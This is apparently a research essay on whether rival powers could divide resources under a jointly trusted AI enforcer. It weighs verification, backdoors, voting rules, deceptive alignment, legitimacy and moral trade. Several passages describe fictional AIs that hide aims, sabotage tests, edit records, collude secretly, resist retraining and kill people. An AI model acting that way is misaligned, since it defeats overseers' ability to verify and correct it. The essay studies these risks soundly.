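An enforcer that can beat A, B and C together can also take all three shares. The six clauses forbid this, but they restrain the enforcer only if its makers succeeded in making it aim to follow them. The parties have to judge whether the makers succeeded before signing, because afterwards they could not correct a mistake by force.

The parties can sign without being certain that the enforcer will stay loyal. In the winner-takes-all race described earlier, a guaranteed 20 percent share was worth about 0.45 to C and the race only 0.2. If f is the chance that the enforcer turns on everyone and leaves them nothing, signing is worth 0.45 × (1 − f) to C, so C should sign if f is below about 55 percent. A's limit is about 37 percent. If A values every galaxy equally and the race would destroy a tenth of them, A's limit falls to 10 percent. These limits are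 high because the race is so bad. If deterrence alone gave each party a 95 percent chance of keeping its share, nobody should accept an enforcer with more than a 5 percent chance of betrayal.

The parties will probably disagree about the risk f. If A's engineers wrote most of the enforcer's code, A might put the risk at 1 percent and C might put it at 50 percent.

### One machine built together

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the major powers build the watchman together. They would first agree on a written specification of its duties. They would then open the training process to one another, so that each can confirm that the builders followed the specification and nobody added a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the system obey whoever knows it. The author thinks it is reasonable to hope for about half of this, with powers that mostly trust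 the process.

Under this design, the parties have four things to check.

1. The specification, code and training data contain nothing that one party slipped in. Each party's engineers and AIs can read all of it.
2. The training run followed them. Inspectors can rerun some of the steps and compare the results, if the chips give the same answer each time.
3. The enforcer's computers run the system that came out of training. Inspectors can compare a short fingerprint calculated from each copy, because changing a single number in the system changes the fingerprint.
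4. The finished system has the aims that the specification describes.

The third check is easy, the fourth is difficult, and the second depends on how much of the training the inspectors rerun. If they reran a random 1 percent of the steps, they would catch a cheat that had to alter 500 steps 99 percent of the time, but one that needed to alter only ten steps about 10 percent of the time. Rerunning everything would double the cost of training, which is a small expense for a machine that will guard galaxies.

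If the enforcer is a single machine, it can't deadlock with itself, but disputes move to whatever body interprets the treaty, and whoever appoints that body wins them. Someone could also capture the enforcer, either through an insider during training or later, when it upgrades itself to stay ahead of other AIs. If each upgrade has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its aims, the chance that this happens at least once in a thousand upgrades is about 63 percent.

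A commenter on the post doubted that anyone could build a machine that cares only about its guard duty. Narrow training sometimes changes how a model behaves in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. The commenter inferred that even a well-trained watchman would pick up many other values and goals, so the signatories couldn't count on it to be politically neutral.

### Two watchmen

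In the fallback from the 2025 post, each great power builds its own watchman. The Chinese machine might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one everyone else. This requires much less verification, because each power has to trust only the machine it built and needs to know little about the other's except that it is no stronger. But a country without a machine would be supervised by a rival's.

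The voting rule determines what happens when two watchmen disagree. Suppose each wrongly sees an attack 1 percent of the time when there is none and misses 1 percent of real attacks, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for using force | Chance of a wrongful strike | Chance of missing a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Either watchman may act alone | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
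| Three watchmen, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three watchmen seem to handle honest errors best, but the table doesn't account for watchmen that are loyal to one party. If A invades C and both watchmen must agree to act, A's machine can withhold its consent and A keeps what it takes. If either may act alone, A's machine can attack B and call it enforcement. With three watchmen, A's and B's machines can outvote C's. In each case the deadlock favours whoever gains from the default, and if nobody respects the default, the stronger machine wins.

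Capture is hardly a risk in this arrangement, since each government controls its own monitoring AI from the start. The bigger danger is that the two AIs collude at the expense of both governments.

Another commenter preferred separate jurisdictions, each with its own watchman, and people free to move to the one that suits them. Some watchmen would let powerful AIs develop or let settlers leave for space, which the commenter saw as protection against a global tyranny. But a settler who left through the laxest jurisdiction could threaten people in all the others.

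### Deciding, checking and acting

The post also describes dividing the enforcer's work among three systems, modelled on the branches of the American government. One decides what would keep the peace, another checks that the decision falls within the enforcer's mandate, and a third carries it out. The parties would have to verify all three systems and the links between them, but each system has a narrower job. The third might not need to be very intelligent. It could be ordinary software that acts only when it receives valid signatures from the other two, and engineers could try to prove that it does nothing else.

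The enforcer can't act without the checker's approval, so if they disagree, it does nothing. An aggressor therefore gains from any delay, and could try to cause one by making its attack look ambiguous. Approving responses in advance for a few clear cases, such as a missile launch, would reduce this risk.

Separating the deciding, checking and acting systems helps only if a thief needs all three. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of falling under someone's control, independently of the others. The chance of losing all three is about 1 in 8,000. But if the acting system controls the weapons and a thief can make it fire without the required signatures, the thief needs only that system, and the chance is 5 percent. The deciding system could also mislead the checker by controlling what it sees, so the checker needs its own satellites and inspectors.

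| Design | What the parties must verify | Who wins a deadlock | Easiest way to capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint machine | Its specification, its training and its aims | Whoever interprets the treaty | A backdoor in training or in an upgrade |
| Two watchmen | Its own machine, and the strength of the other | Whoever benefits from the default, or the stronger machine | Its own government, or a deal between the machines |
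| Separate systems | Three narrower systems and the links between them | The checker, so nothing happens | Seizing the system that holds the weapons |

### A treaty written by the wrong authors

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a jointly built enforcer whose makers are untrustworthy. In both of the story's endings, an AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty between the United States and China.

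In the worse ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs both hide aims of their own. After an arms race, the two governments agree in 2029 to replace these AIs with a shared successor, which is supposed to want both countries and everyone else to flourish. The AIs propose the plan and design the successor and its hardware together. International monitors watch the old chips being replaced with the new ones. But the successor's real goal is a compromise between the two AIs' hidden aims. It behaves so well that public trust grows every week, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

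The other ending is closer to a partition. The American AI, Safer-4, is loyal, but its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is not. American diplomats offer to prove that DeepCent-2 is disloyal if they can examine its weights, the numbers that make up the model, but China suspects a trick. China does run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes, possibly by sabotaging them. DeepCent-2 then secretly offers to divide space with Safer-4, which would get most of the resources. A public peace treaty hides this deal, and the same machine enforces both agreements.

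In this scenario, the AI Consensus-1 puts the treaty above later orders and attempts to retrain it. New chips can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway. Nobody has to find every old chip, because once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a coup that the AIs have planned for years, and the government that signed the treaty falls.

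The monitors in this story correctly confirm which chips and software each side uses, but this doesn't reveal the secret agreement inside the software. A, B and C would also rely on AIs to design their enforcer, so each party must be able to trust its own AI before it can trust the enforcer. Otherwise, C could end up with an enforcer that faithfully carries out a treaty C never saw.

A 2026 scenario written with the AI Futures Project, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, describes a harder transition with three AIs. One disloyal AI gets 50 percent of space, another gets 25 percent, and a loyal AI manages the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Making enough chips that can run only the new enforcer takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between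 the remaining chips, and they still have to hope that hidden computers make up less than 5 percent of the total. Tamper-resistant devices then let auditors confirm that no server is training AI, so governments lift the limits on the cables, and data centres gradually reopen. The AIs are only fairly sure that they have built their bargain into the enforcer.

Both stories are fiction, so they show how such a plan could fail but not that it probably would. They also show that any enforcer that resists tampering, so that A can't retrain it for A's benefit, would also stop all three parties from correcting a bad goal.

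### What inspectors can learn about an AI's aims

Summarising the research in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) reports that tools for looking inside AI models now work on commercial systems, but they identify individual features of a model's processing and do not explain its decisions. Weaker models can partly supervise stronger ones, but nobody has yet shown how to make a system accept correction if it is capable enough to resist. Rost adds that the field moves quickly, so some of these problems may prove easier than they look.

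Inspectors in 2026 can learn a good deal about how developers built a system and what it does in tests, but not what it would do once nobody could stop it. If a system behaves well in 3,000 realistic tests, they can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 similar cases. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Rost cites work on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its makers' goals during evaluation but pursues others later.

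Suppose the parties think there is a 5 percent chance that their enforcer is only pretending to be trustworthy. If a faker would pass every test, the chance is still 5 percent after a million passed tests. If the tests would expose half of all fakers, passing them lowers the chance to about 2.6 percent, and if they would expose 99 in 100, to about 0.05 percent. So the parties should care much more about how likely each test is to catch a faker than about how many tests they run. A long record of good behaviour has the same weakness, because a patient faker would build up the same record, as in the worse ending of *AI 2027*.

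Using AIs to examine one another may help, but it also gives a dishonest AI a chance to argue its case. In the 2026 scenario, the loyal and disloyal AIs test each other for a week. The disloyal one has already edited its records and draws attention to its rival's most suspicious behaviour, so the human experts can't reach a clear verdict. Real inspectors would face a similar difficulty if their understanding depended on the AI's explanations.

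### A flaw in every copy

Careful testing might leave a 1 percent chance that a design has a fatal flaw, so parties that copy the design everywhere have a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Forethought worries about this in its plan for probes because every watchman would hold a decisive advantage over its colony. It suggests building very different watchmen that enforce the same code. But with ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of all stars, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent.

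| | Identical copies | Ten different designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that something fails | 1% | 9.6% |
| Average loss if each failure stays local | 1% of all stars | 1% of all stars |
| Chance of losing everything if failures stay local | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Chance of losing everything if any failure spreads | 1% | 9.6% |

If failures stay local, using ten different designs instead of one doesn't reduce the average loss, but it nearly eliminates the chance of losing everything. If one failure can destroy everyone, using ten designs makes total loss almost ten times as likely. Between these extremes, ten designs give a lower chance of total loss than one as long as each failure has less than about a 10 percent chance of spreading.

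The parties could use several enforcer designs to guard property, since the theft of stars might stay local, and a single, thoroughly tested design to watch for the few dangers that would spread, such as a vacuum catastrophe.

Ten designs also have to be truly different. If half of the 1 percent risk comes from training methods that all ten share, there is still a 0.5 percent chance that they all fail together. That is half the risk of total loss with one design, whereas the risk would be 1 in 10²⁰ if the ten failed independently. Separate systems that decide, check and act could have the same problem, since a company might well train all three from one model.

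### Changing the rules

The 2025 post expresses hope that a watchman can avoid locking in the future because it only keeps the peace and leaves the universe undivided. That reasoning doesn't apply to an enforcer of a partition, whose job is to defend an early division. Forethought accepts that even its own narrow code would lock something in. It regards this as close to the least lock-in that would prevent catastrophe, and less than would come from filling space with a single kind of blissful matter or letting one wise AI make every important decision.

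The parties could decide amendments by majority vote. According to one critic, *AI 2040* would ban a risky training practice if a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining clout, considered it unsafe. If A, B and C hold 40, 40 and 20 percent of the clout, any two of them make a majority, so C's vote initially matters as much as A's. But two parties can also change the third's share, and if A ever holds more than half of the clout, A decides alone. The critic objects that such a rule merely lets strong countries use their power in a well-informed way, whereas agreements between peers should limit what raw bargaining power can achieve.

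The 2025 post would instead require a consensus of the major powers to change the watchman's duties or retire it. This protects C while C still counts as a major power, but it makes sensible changes hard. If each party independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting a good amendment, three parties all agree about half the time, and ten all agree only 11 percent of the time. As shares split between successors, more parties would have to agree, and the code would gradually become almost impossible to change.

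The US Constitution, which the post cites as evidence that rivals can compromise, has similar rules. Its drafters protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808 and gave each state equal votes in the Senate, which no state can lose without its consent. The slave trade protection has expired, but the Senate protection is still in force, so California has the same number of senators as Wyoming. Enslaved people had no say in either bargain, and anyone created after A, B and C sign their agreement would likewise have had no say in it.

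People may also change their minds about the division itself. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* predicts that people will become much more open to redistribution once AI removes work as a way to get ahead. Under a consensus rule, whoever holds the most galaxies could still block redistribution.

*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members reauthorise them. It cites Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary first terms made other countries more willing to join.

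Temporary terms work better for a satellite network than for a division of territory. If the enforcer lapses after 50 years and A has grown enough by then to take B's share, B's loss depends on how much it values later years. If B values each year at 0.95 times the year before, its 50 years are worth 92 percent of a permanent share. At 0.99, they are worth only about 40 percent. A also has a strong reason to refuse renewal. Having the enforcer continue unless everyone votes to end it would remove that incentive, but also most of the protection against lock-in. The parties could let powers such as routine inspection lapse while keeping the limits on attack.

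A voluntary exit would avoid some of these problems. The post's author thinks countries might eventually form a world government, which the watchman would allow as long as nobody was coerced.

The shutdown procedure raises the same problem as amendment. If any one party can switch the enforcer off, A can do so just before it attacks. If two keys are enough, A and B can switch it off and divide C's share. If all three are needed, a party that has captured the enforcer can keep it running by withholding its key. A waiting period before shutdown would help C a little, especially if C's arms cap rose as soon as the other two voted for a shutdown.

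### Keeping surveillance from becoming control

The enforcer has to watch for weapons, hidden computers and rival AIs, and whoever captured it would get all that information. A commenter on the 2025 post thought a global body with this surveillance and a monopoly on force would be alarmingly close to worldwide authoritarianism, and therefore an existential risk itself. The commenter would rather speed up defensive technology.

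Governments that spy on their citizens have usually needed many people to cooperate. The East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million inhabitants, whereas one AI could eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies. On the night the Berlin Wall opened in 1989, a secret police officer raised the barrier at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing without orders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns that AI officials could lack this kind of freedom. Human officials may fear prosecution, care about their reputations or have crises of conscience, but a government could build AIs that obey without hesitation and cover their tracks.

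Inspectors that report only on banned items, like those proposed earlier for weapons searches, would reduce the danger. Forethought cites proposals of this kind as "structured transparency". A, B and C could also require two parties' approval before anyone reads more than the agreed report, and have the enforcer publish how often this happens. These safeguards protect people from their governments and from rival parties, but not from the enforcer itself, which sees the raw data before it reports anything.

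The parties could make the enforcer less dangerous by having people carry out its orders, since people can refuse. But people would be slow, and A's soldiers might refuse to act against A. People may still be worth including for decisions that can wait a few days, such as entering a share or removing a government from its own weapons plants.

### Whether it could have the right to rule

An enforcer could keep the peace for centuries without having any right to do so. Rost asks whether a superintelligence with limited powers could ever have legitimate authority, and defines such an arrangement by five conditions.

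1. An AI far more capable than any human institution has a defined role within several levels of government.
2. A constitution limits it to a specified area, such as checking compliance with treaties.
3. National and local governments keep full authority over everything they haven't delegated.
4. People can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it through established procedures.
5. It needs regular reauthorisation.

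Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, since the question hardly arises otherwise. An enforcer of the six clauses could meet these conditions if the parties gave it an expiry date. Rost then applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research.

| Test | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
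| Non-domination | Can people stop it from interfering as it pleases? | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it stick to tasks that lower levels can't do? | Fails, but better institutions might fix it |
| Resilience | Can the rest of the system survive its failure? | Fails, but better institutions might fix it |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it answer for what it does? | Depends mainly on technical progress |
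| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |

Four of the six failures are structural, meaning they follow from the gap in ability and would remain in any version that met the five conditions. On subsidiarity, Rost expects the AI's role to grow even if it never breaks a rule. Legislatures would hand over more tasks because it handled the earlier ones well, emergencies would justify exceptions, and unclear boundaries between tasks would give it reasons to take on the next one.

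Rost also argues that existing checks work because they fail separately. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. If three such checks each independently miss an abuse 10 percent of the time, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. With a superintelligence, every check depends on people being able to evaluate what it did. If they can't, all three fail together, and the chance of missing an abuse could be 10 percent.

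Roman dictators are Rost's example of powerful rulers who accepted limits. The Senate could appoint one for at most six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, once he had ended the crisis. Such men depended on the approval of people who could punish them. As that dependence weakened, so did the limits, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A superintelligence might have no reason, even at the start, to fear anyone's disapproval.

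One objection is that these tests come from democratic theory, so a ruler whom nobody can understand was certain to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which a rigged test would not produce. That reply is fair, but the tests compare an enforcer with an ideal, not with the parties' alternatives. Without an enforcer, A and B already have power over C, and C might reasonably prefer one ruler bound by a short code to two bound by none.

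A thin target also makes the legitimacy problem less severe. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results. Anyone can see whether an army crossed C's border, even if nobody understands how the enforcer stopped it. But if the enforcer destroys a plant because it predicts the plant would have made illegal weapons, the only evidence that it was right is its own prediction. People can judge enforcement of clause 1 by results more easily than enforcement of clauses 2 and 4, which is a reason to have the enforcer rely on inspections and warnings wherever time allows.

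Because A, B and C signed, the enforcer has some legitimacy that it lacks in Rost's general case, but their descendants will live under it without having signed anything. Regular reauthorisation would give those generations a say, but it would also make C's share depend on each vote.

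## Whether a minimal target is easier to agree on than a merged one

A trustworthy enforcer is no use to A, B and C if they can't agree on what it should enforce. Supporters of partition expect agreement to be easier than it would be with a merged target, because the parties would have to settle only a few clauses and not a goal for the whole future. But even a few clauses can be hard to negotiate if each one decides something that a party would fight over. How much easier a minimal target is to agree on also depends on how hard it would be to agree on a merged one.

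### What merging requires

The standard recipe for combining several parties' values comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that a number, called a utility, measures how much each person wants each outcome, and that people choose between risks by their expected utility. He assumed the same of the group, and added the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group prefers it too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual ones. For A, B and C, the merged target would be

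U = w_A·U_A + w_B·U_B + w_C·U_C,

and a superintelligence would choose whatever makes U largest.

*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* points out that the original theorem doesn't set the weights, so some people can count for more than others. Some critics have doubted that the theorem tells us much about ethics at all, a complaint Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) trace to the economist Amartya Sen.

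A party's weight in U also doesn't equal its share of the resources. Suppose A, B and C each want as many galaxies as possible, and their weights are 40, 40 and 20 percent. A galaxy that goes to C adds half as much to U as one that goes to A or B, so C gets nothing. If each party's utility is instead the square root of its resources, as in the earlier example of the race, each party's share is proportional to the square of its weight, and C gets 11 percent. To give C 20 percent, the weights would have to be about 37, 37 and 26. C would need to know A's and B's utility functions to work out what share a weight of 26 would give it.

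C might ask for the formula to include a term that rewards equality. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post that applies the theorem to Yudkowsky's plan, advises against such additions because they conflict with the theorem's axioms.

Fixed weights fail in a different way when the parties hold different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this bet, although neither cares about the colour.

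A robot with fixed weights can't settle the bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Splitting the cake scores 20, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Alice if r is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it in between. To do better, the robot must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the robot sees. If Alice and Bob start at one half each and the cake is red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Alice's weight is then above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake.

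Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had larger bargains in mind, such as two nations deciding whether to build one extremely powerful AI together. The AI's policy gives more weight over time to the party whose forecasts prove more accurate. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and in each of ten successive tests A's forecast gave 60 percent to what happened and B's gave 40 percent. A's weight then grows to 98 percent. Critch proves that a policy without such shifts misses gains that both parties, by their own beliefs when they sign, would want. B signs because it expects to be the better forecaster, but by the tenth test it will want to get out, so a merged target has a commitment problem of its own.

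His theorem also doesn't settle how much weight each party gets, because a machine that serves A and ignores B meets its conditions. Negotiators would still have to choose weights that leave each party better off than its fallback, meaning what it can expect without an agreement. Each party could gain by exaggerating its fallback, or by misreporting what it wants while the machine learns its values.

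If the machine is to act on what people would want after reflection, someone has to decide how that reflection should work. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists choices such as how to resolve contradictions in one person's wishes, which arguments should count as persuasive, and how far people may drift from their starting views.

| What the parties must settle | Merged target | Partition with a thin target |
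|---|---|---|
| What each party wants | All of it, in a form the machine can use | Only what it wants from the others |
| How much each party counts | Weights on a common scale | Shares of resources |
| Whose beliefs to use | Each party's own, with shifting weights | Each owner's at home, the enforcer's at the border |
| What happens if talks fail | Each party's fallback today | Each party's fallback today, and a new one for every later dispute |

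### Why fewer questions should help

With a minimal target, the parties have to agree on the clauses but can have different reasons for accepting them. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls gave the classic account of how people with different religions and philosophies can support the same political principles, each on moral grounds drawn from their own view. B might accept the ban on conquest because God forbids it, and A because war is wasteful.

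Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, which *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes as an instrumental agreement. Rawls's example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both still thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so either would have dropped toleration on becoming strong enough. A treaty that A, B and C sign only because they fear the race is a modus vivendi. An enforcer makes such a treaty last longer, because A can no longer break it by growing stronger than B. But the parties would need something closer to a consensus whenever they had to renew or amend the enforcer's duties.

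The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an even less demanding form of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree on a sentence. Such agreements work less well in unforeseen cases, because people extend a rule according to their reasons for it. If A's solar collectors darken C's planets, A and B may disagree about whether this breaks the rule, because A sees no waste and B sees a sin.

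A short list also gives the parties fewer chances to disagree. If they had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each question, independently of the rest, they would agree on all of six questions 53 percent of the time and on all of 60 questions 0.2 percent of the time. But real negotiators give way on one question to win another, and a longer agenda gives them more to exchange.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* cites the US Constitution, with its compromises over the slave trade and the Senate, as grounds for optimism. A union was so clearly in the states' common interest that many different compromises were better than none. The author expects AI to help the great powers find a compromise of this kind. The comparison makes agreement look easier than it would be, since the thirteen states had just won a war together and shared a language and a legal tradition. They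 also created a Congress and courts to settle what they had left open, including the future of slavery, but within 75 years the states fought a civil war over it.

Partition is for parties that can build an AI that does what they ask but don't want to ask for the same thing. One commenter under the post rejected the middle position with an argument that leaves out this case. If AI might cause extinction, the commenter argued, people shouldn't give it the power to settle international conflicts, and if it won't, they should give it more ambitious goals than keeping the peace. The philosopher William MacAskill gives another reason for modest aims in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He says philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian, so he would aim for a good way station from which society can steer itself towards something better.

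### Hard questions that return at the signing

The parties still have to agree on the size of each share, and any increase in one party's share comes out of the others'. A, B and C had 40, 40 and 20 percent chances of winning the race. If the value each places on resources grows with the square root of the amount, A and B will each accept anything above 16 percent rather than race, and C will accept anything above 4 percent. These minimum shares add up to 36 percent, which leaves 64 percent to bargain over. This wide range makes some deal likely, as it did in 1787, but it also rewards whoever holds out longest. If the parties instead value every galaxy equally and the race would destroy a tenth of them, the minimum shares add up to 90 percent and only 10 percent is in dispute.

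The share a party will accept also depends on when it is offered. Forethought points out that people who still lack basic goods might get most of what they want from a small share of resources, while people who are already very rich may want each further galaxy as much as the last. So C might accept 5 percent in a year when that would end its poverty, but refuse it a decade later if it had become rich by then.

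A further difficulty is that a ban on war can itself favor one side. Suppose A and B both claim an island worth 10 to either of them, and B holds it. A war would destroy a fifth of its value and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each expects 4 from fighting. With war as the last resort, neither accepts less than 4, and a settlement would give each of them between 4 and 6. If an enforcer bans war, B keeps the island when talks fail and has no reason to offer A anything. A therefore loses at least 4, even though the ban doesn't address who owns the island.

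A will see this before it signs. The commenter who pointed out this effect under the 2025 post warned that a major power may object if the new fallback leaves it worse off than it expects to be without a treaty. The commenter thought large enough gains might still produce a compromise, but the parties might have to start by settling the hard questions that the watchman was supposed to let them postpone.

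Unclaimed galaxies have no current owner to keep them by default, so a first treaty that left some undivided would need a rule for what happens to them if later talks fail.

| Rule if the talks fail | Who gains |
|---|---|
| Whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy | The party with the fastest probes, and the race returns |
| Nobody may use it | The party that can wait longest |
| The parties divide it equally | C, which gets a third instead of 20 percent |
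| They divide it by present wealth | A and B |

None of these rules is neutral, and each would shape the talks even if they never failed.

Taiwan raises the same difficulty on Earth. If the treaty protects the island, China gives up the option of force. If the treaty makes an exception, as the post's author reluctantly considers, the other signatories agree in advance not to intervene. If the treaty leaves Taiwan out, the question goes to the procedure for doubtful cases, and the parties will fight over what that procedure should be. Another commenter doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. A merged target wouldn't have to name Taiwan, because the machine would weigh everyone's wishes about it. But China and the United States would each try to predict the result, and whichever expected to lose would refuse to sign.

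Even a perfect set of borders can conflict with what everyone wants. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that no general rule for combining preferences can always respect the Pareto principle and also give at least two people a private sphere in which their own choice decides. His example concerns Prude, Lewd and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

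| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Prude and Lewd each decide about their own reading, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, yet both would rather Prude read it than Lewd. With the preferences Econlib sets out, society ranks nobody reading above Prude reading, Prude reading above Lewd reading, and Lewd reading above nobody reading, which is a cycle. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains that the outcome is awkward for liberals because the Pareto principle requires Prude to read a book he would choose to leave alone.

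Parties with separate shares can also end up with an outcome that both like less than an available alternative. Suppose A and B can hold only one festival. A finds the festival indecent, but would rather host a tame version than let B host a wild one. B would most like A to host. If each party rules its own share, A declines and B hosts, though both would prefer A to host. Giving the shares a different philosophical basis may not help. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List, 2004) finds a version of this paradox in republican theories, which define freedom as freedom from domination.

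One solution is to require unanimity only for the code of rights and accept whatever people do within it. The parties could also make a deal in which B gives up its festival and A promises to host one. But once B has given up its festival, A would rather cancel and have no festival at all, so someone has to hold A to its promise.

### Trading between shares

Ord calls such a deal a moral trade when differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She starts giving 1 percent of her income to the poor in exchange for him becoming a vegetarian, and the world is better by both their standards.

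Moral trade could be worth far more between owners of galaxies. Suppose A wants as many resources as possible and would use a thousandth of its 8 billion galaxies for cruel purposes. B needs only 1 percent of the resources but cares about cruelty anywhere. Suppose B values that 1 percent at 10 and loses 1 for every million galaxies used for cruelty. B offers A 39 of its 40 percentage points of the resources for a ban on cruelty in everything A owns. The ban and its inspections lower the value of A's resources by 5 percent.

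| | A's share | B's share | Galaxies used for cruelty | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 40 | 40 | 8 million | 40 | 2 |
| Trade | 79 | 1 | None | 75 | 10 |

A and B both gain, and C keeps its 20 percent. A would accept as little as 2.1 points, so A and B would bargain over the amount. B would also need a separate deal with C if C's share contained cruelty. C has reason to worry about A holding 79 percent. If votes on the enforcer's duties followed current shares, A could now rewrite those duties alone, so the treaty would have to fix each party's share of the votes before anyone traded.

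The trade depends on an enforcer that can act inside A's share. Once B has handed over 39 points, it has one point left and A has 79, so B can't punish a breach. For ordinary moral trades, Ord suggests that the parties put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. Cheating would be worth about 4 points to A, so if an inspector catches one breach in five, A needs to have about 20 points at stake to be deterred. Only an agent that A can't overpower could hold such a deposit.

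The enforcer would need a duty to enforce registered contracts, much like Forethought's optional contracts between star systems, but it wouldn't have to share B's view of cruelty. A and B would have to write a definition of cruelty that they both accept, but they wouldn't have to persuade C of anything. Such contracts would let a partition recover some of what merging offers, including hybrid goods, Forethought's term for uses of resources that satisfy two views at once. For example, one party that cares only about bliss and another that cares only about wisdom could build a single society whose members have both.

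In Critch's setting, any policy that cannot be changed to benefit every party maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. This suggests that if A, B and C traded until nothing more could benefit them all, the result would match a merged target with some set of weights. They would never have to agree on those weights, because the shares and the bargaining would determine them.

Ord says a moral trade needs two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised, which inspectors can supply. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done it anyway, and Ord thinks contract law can't provide it. Someone who agrees to become a vegetarian as part of a trade might have become one without it. In the same way, a party paid not to build torture chambers might never have built them, and it has a reason to draw up plans for them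 once it knows that another party will pay. Forethought fears that threats could consume much of the value of the future even if parties carry out only a few. It adds that a legal system that reliably prevented threats might be neither acceptable to everyone nor stable.

Some groups also have little to offer each other in trade. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods. Each would gain less from trading with the other than with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Two parties that each want every galaxy for their own highly specific purpose would also gain little from trading with each other. Trade works best when one side is easy to satisfy. If most people want an ordinary happy society and a smaller group wants the greatest total welfare, the first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy,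 and both would get nearly everything they want.

Keeping separate shares also protects minorities from a danger of collective decisions. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority might ban the goods a minority values most. It compares this to the ban on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist could see as a ban on the best things money can buy.

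Survey evidence on whether people would make such trades is limited but fairly encouraging. In an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) reports two experiments on about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. He offered them deals in which supporters of opposing causes would each redirect a planned donation to a neutral charity. Large majorities were open to this, more for party politics than for abortion. But people with stronger views were less willing, and they worried most about whether the other side would keep its word. An enforcer could ease that worry, though it would do less about the next most common objection, discomfort with putting a price on beliefs. Telling people that legislators trade votes made them less willing. The leaders who negotiate a partition will probably hold stronger views than the average respondent, and they will have much more at stake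 than a donation.

Real attempts have been small. Before the 2012 US election, the website Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donors and send their money to charities instead of campaigns. It closed before making any trades, and Ord attributes the closure to unresolved questions about election law.

### Agreement on words and on cases

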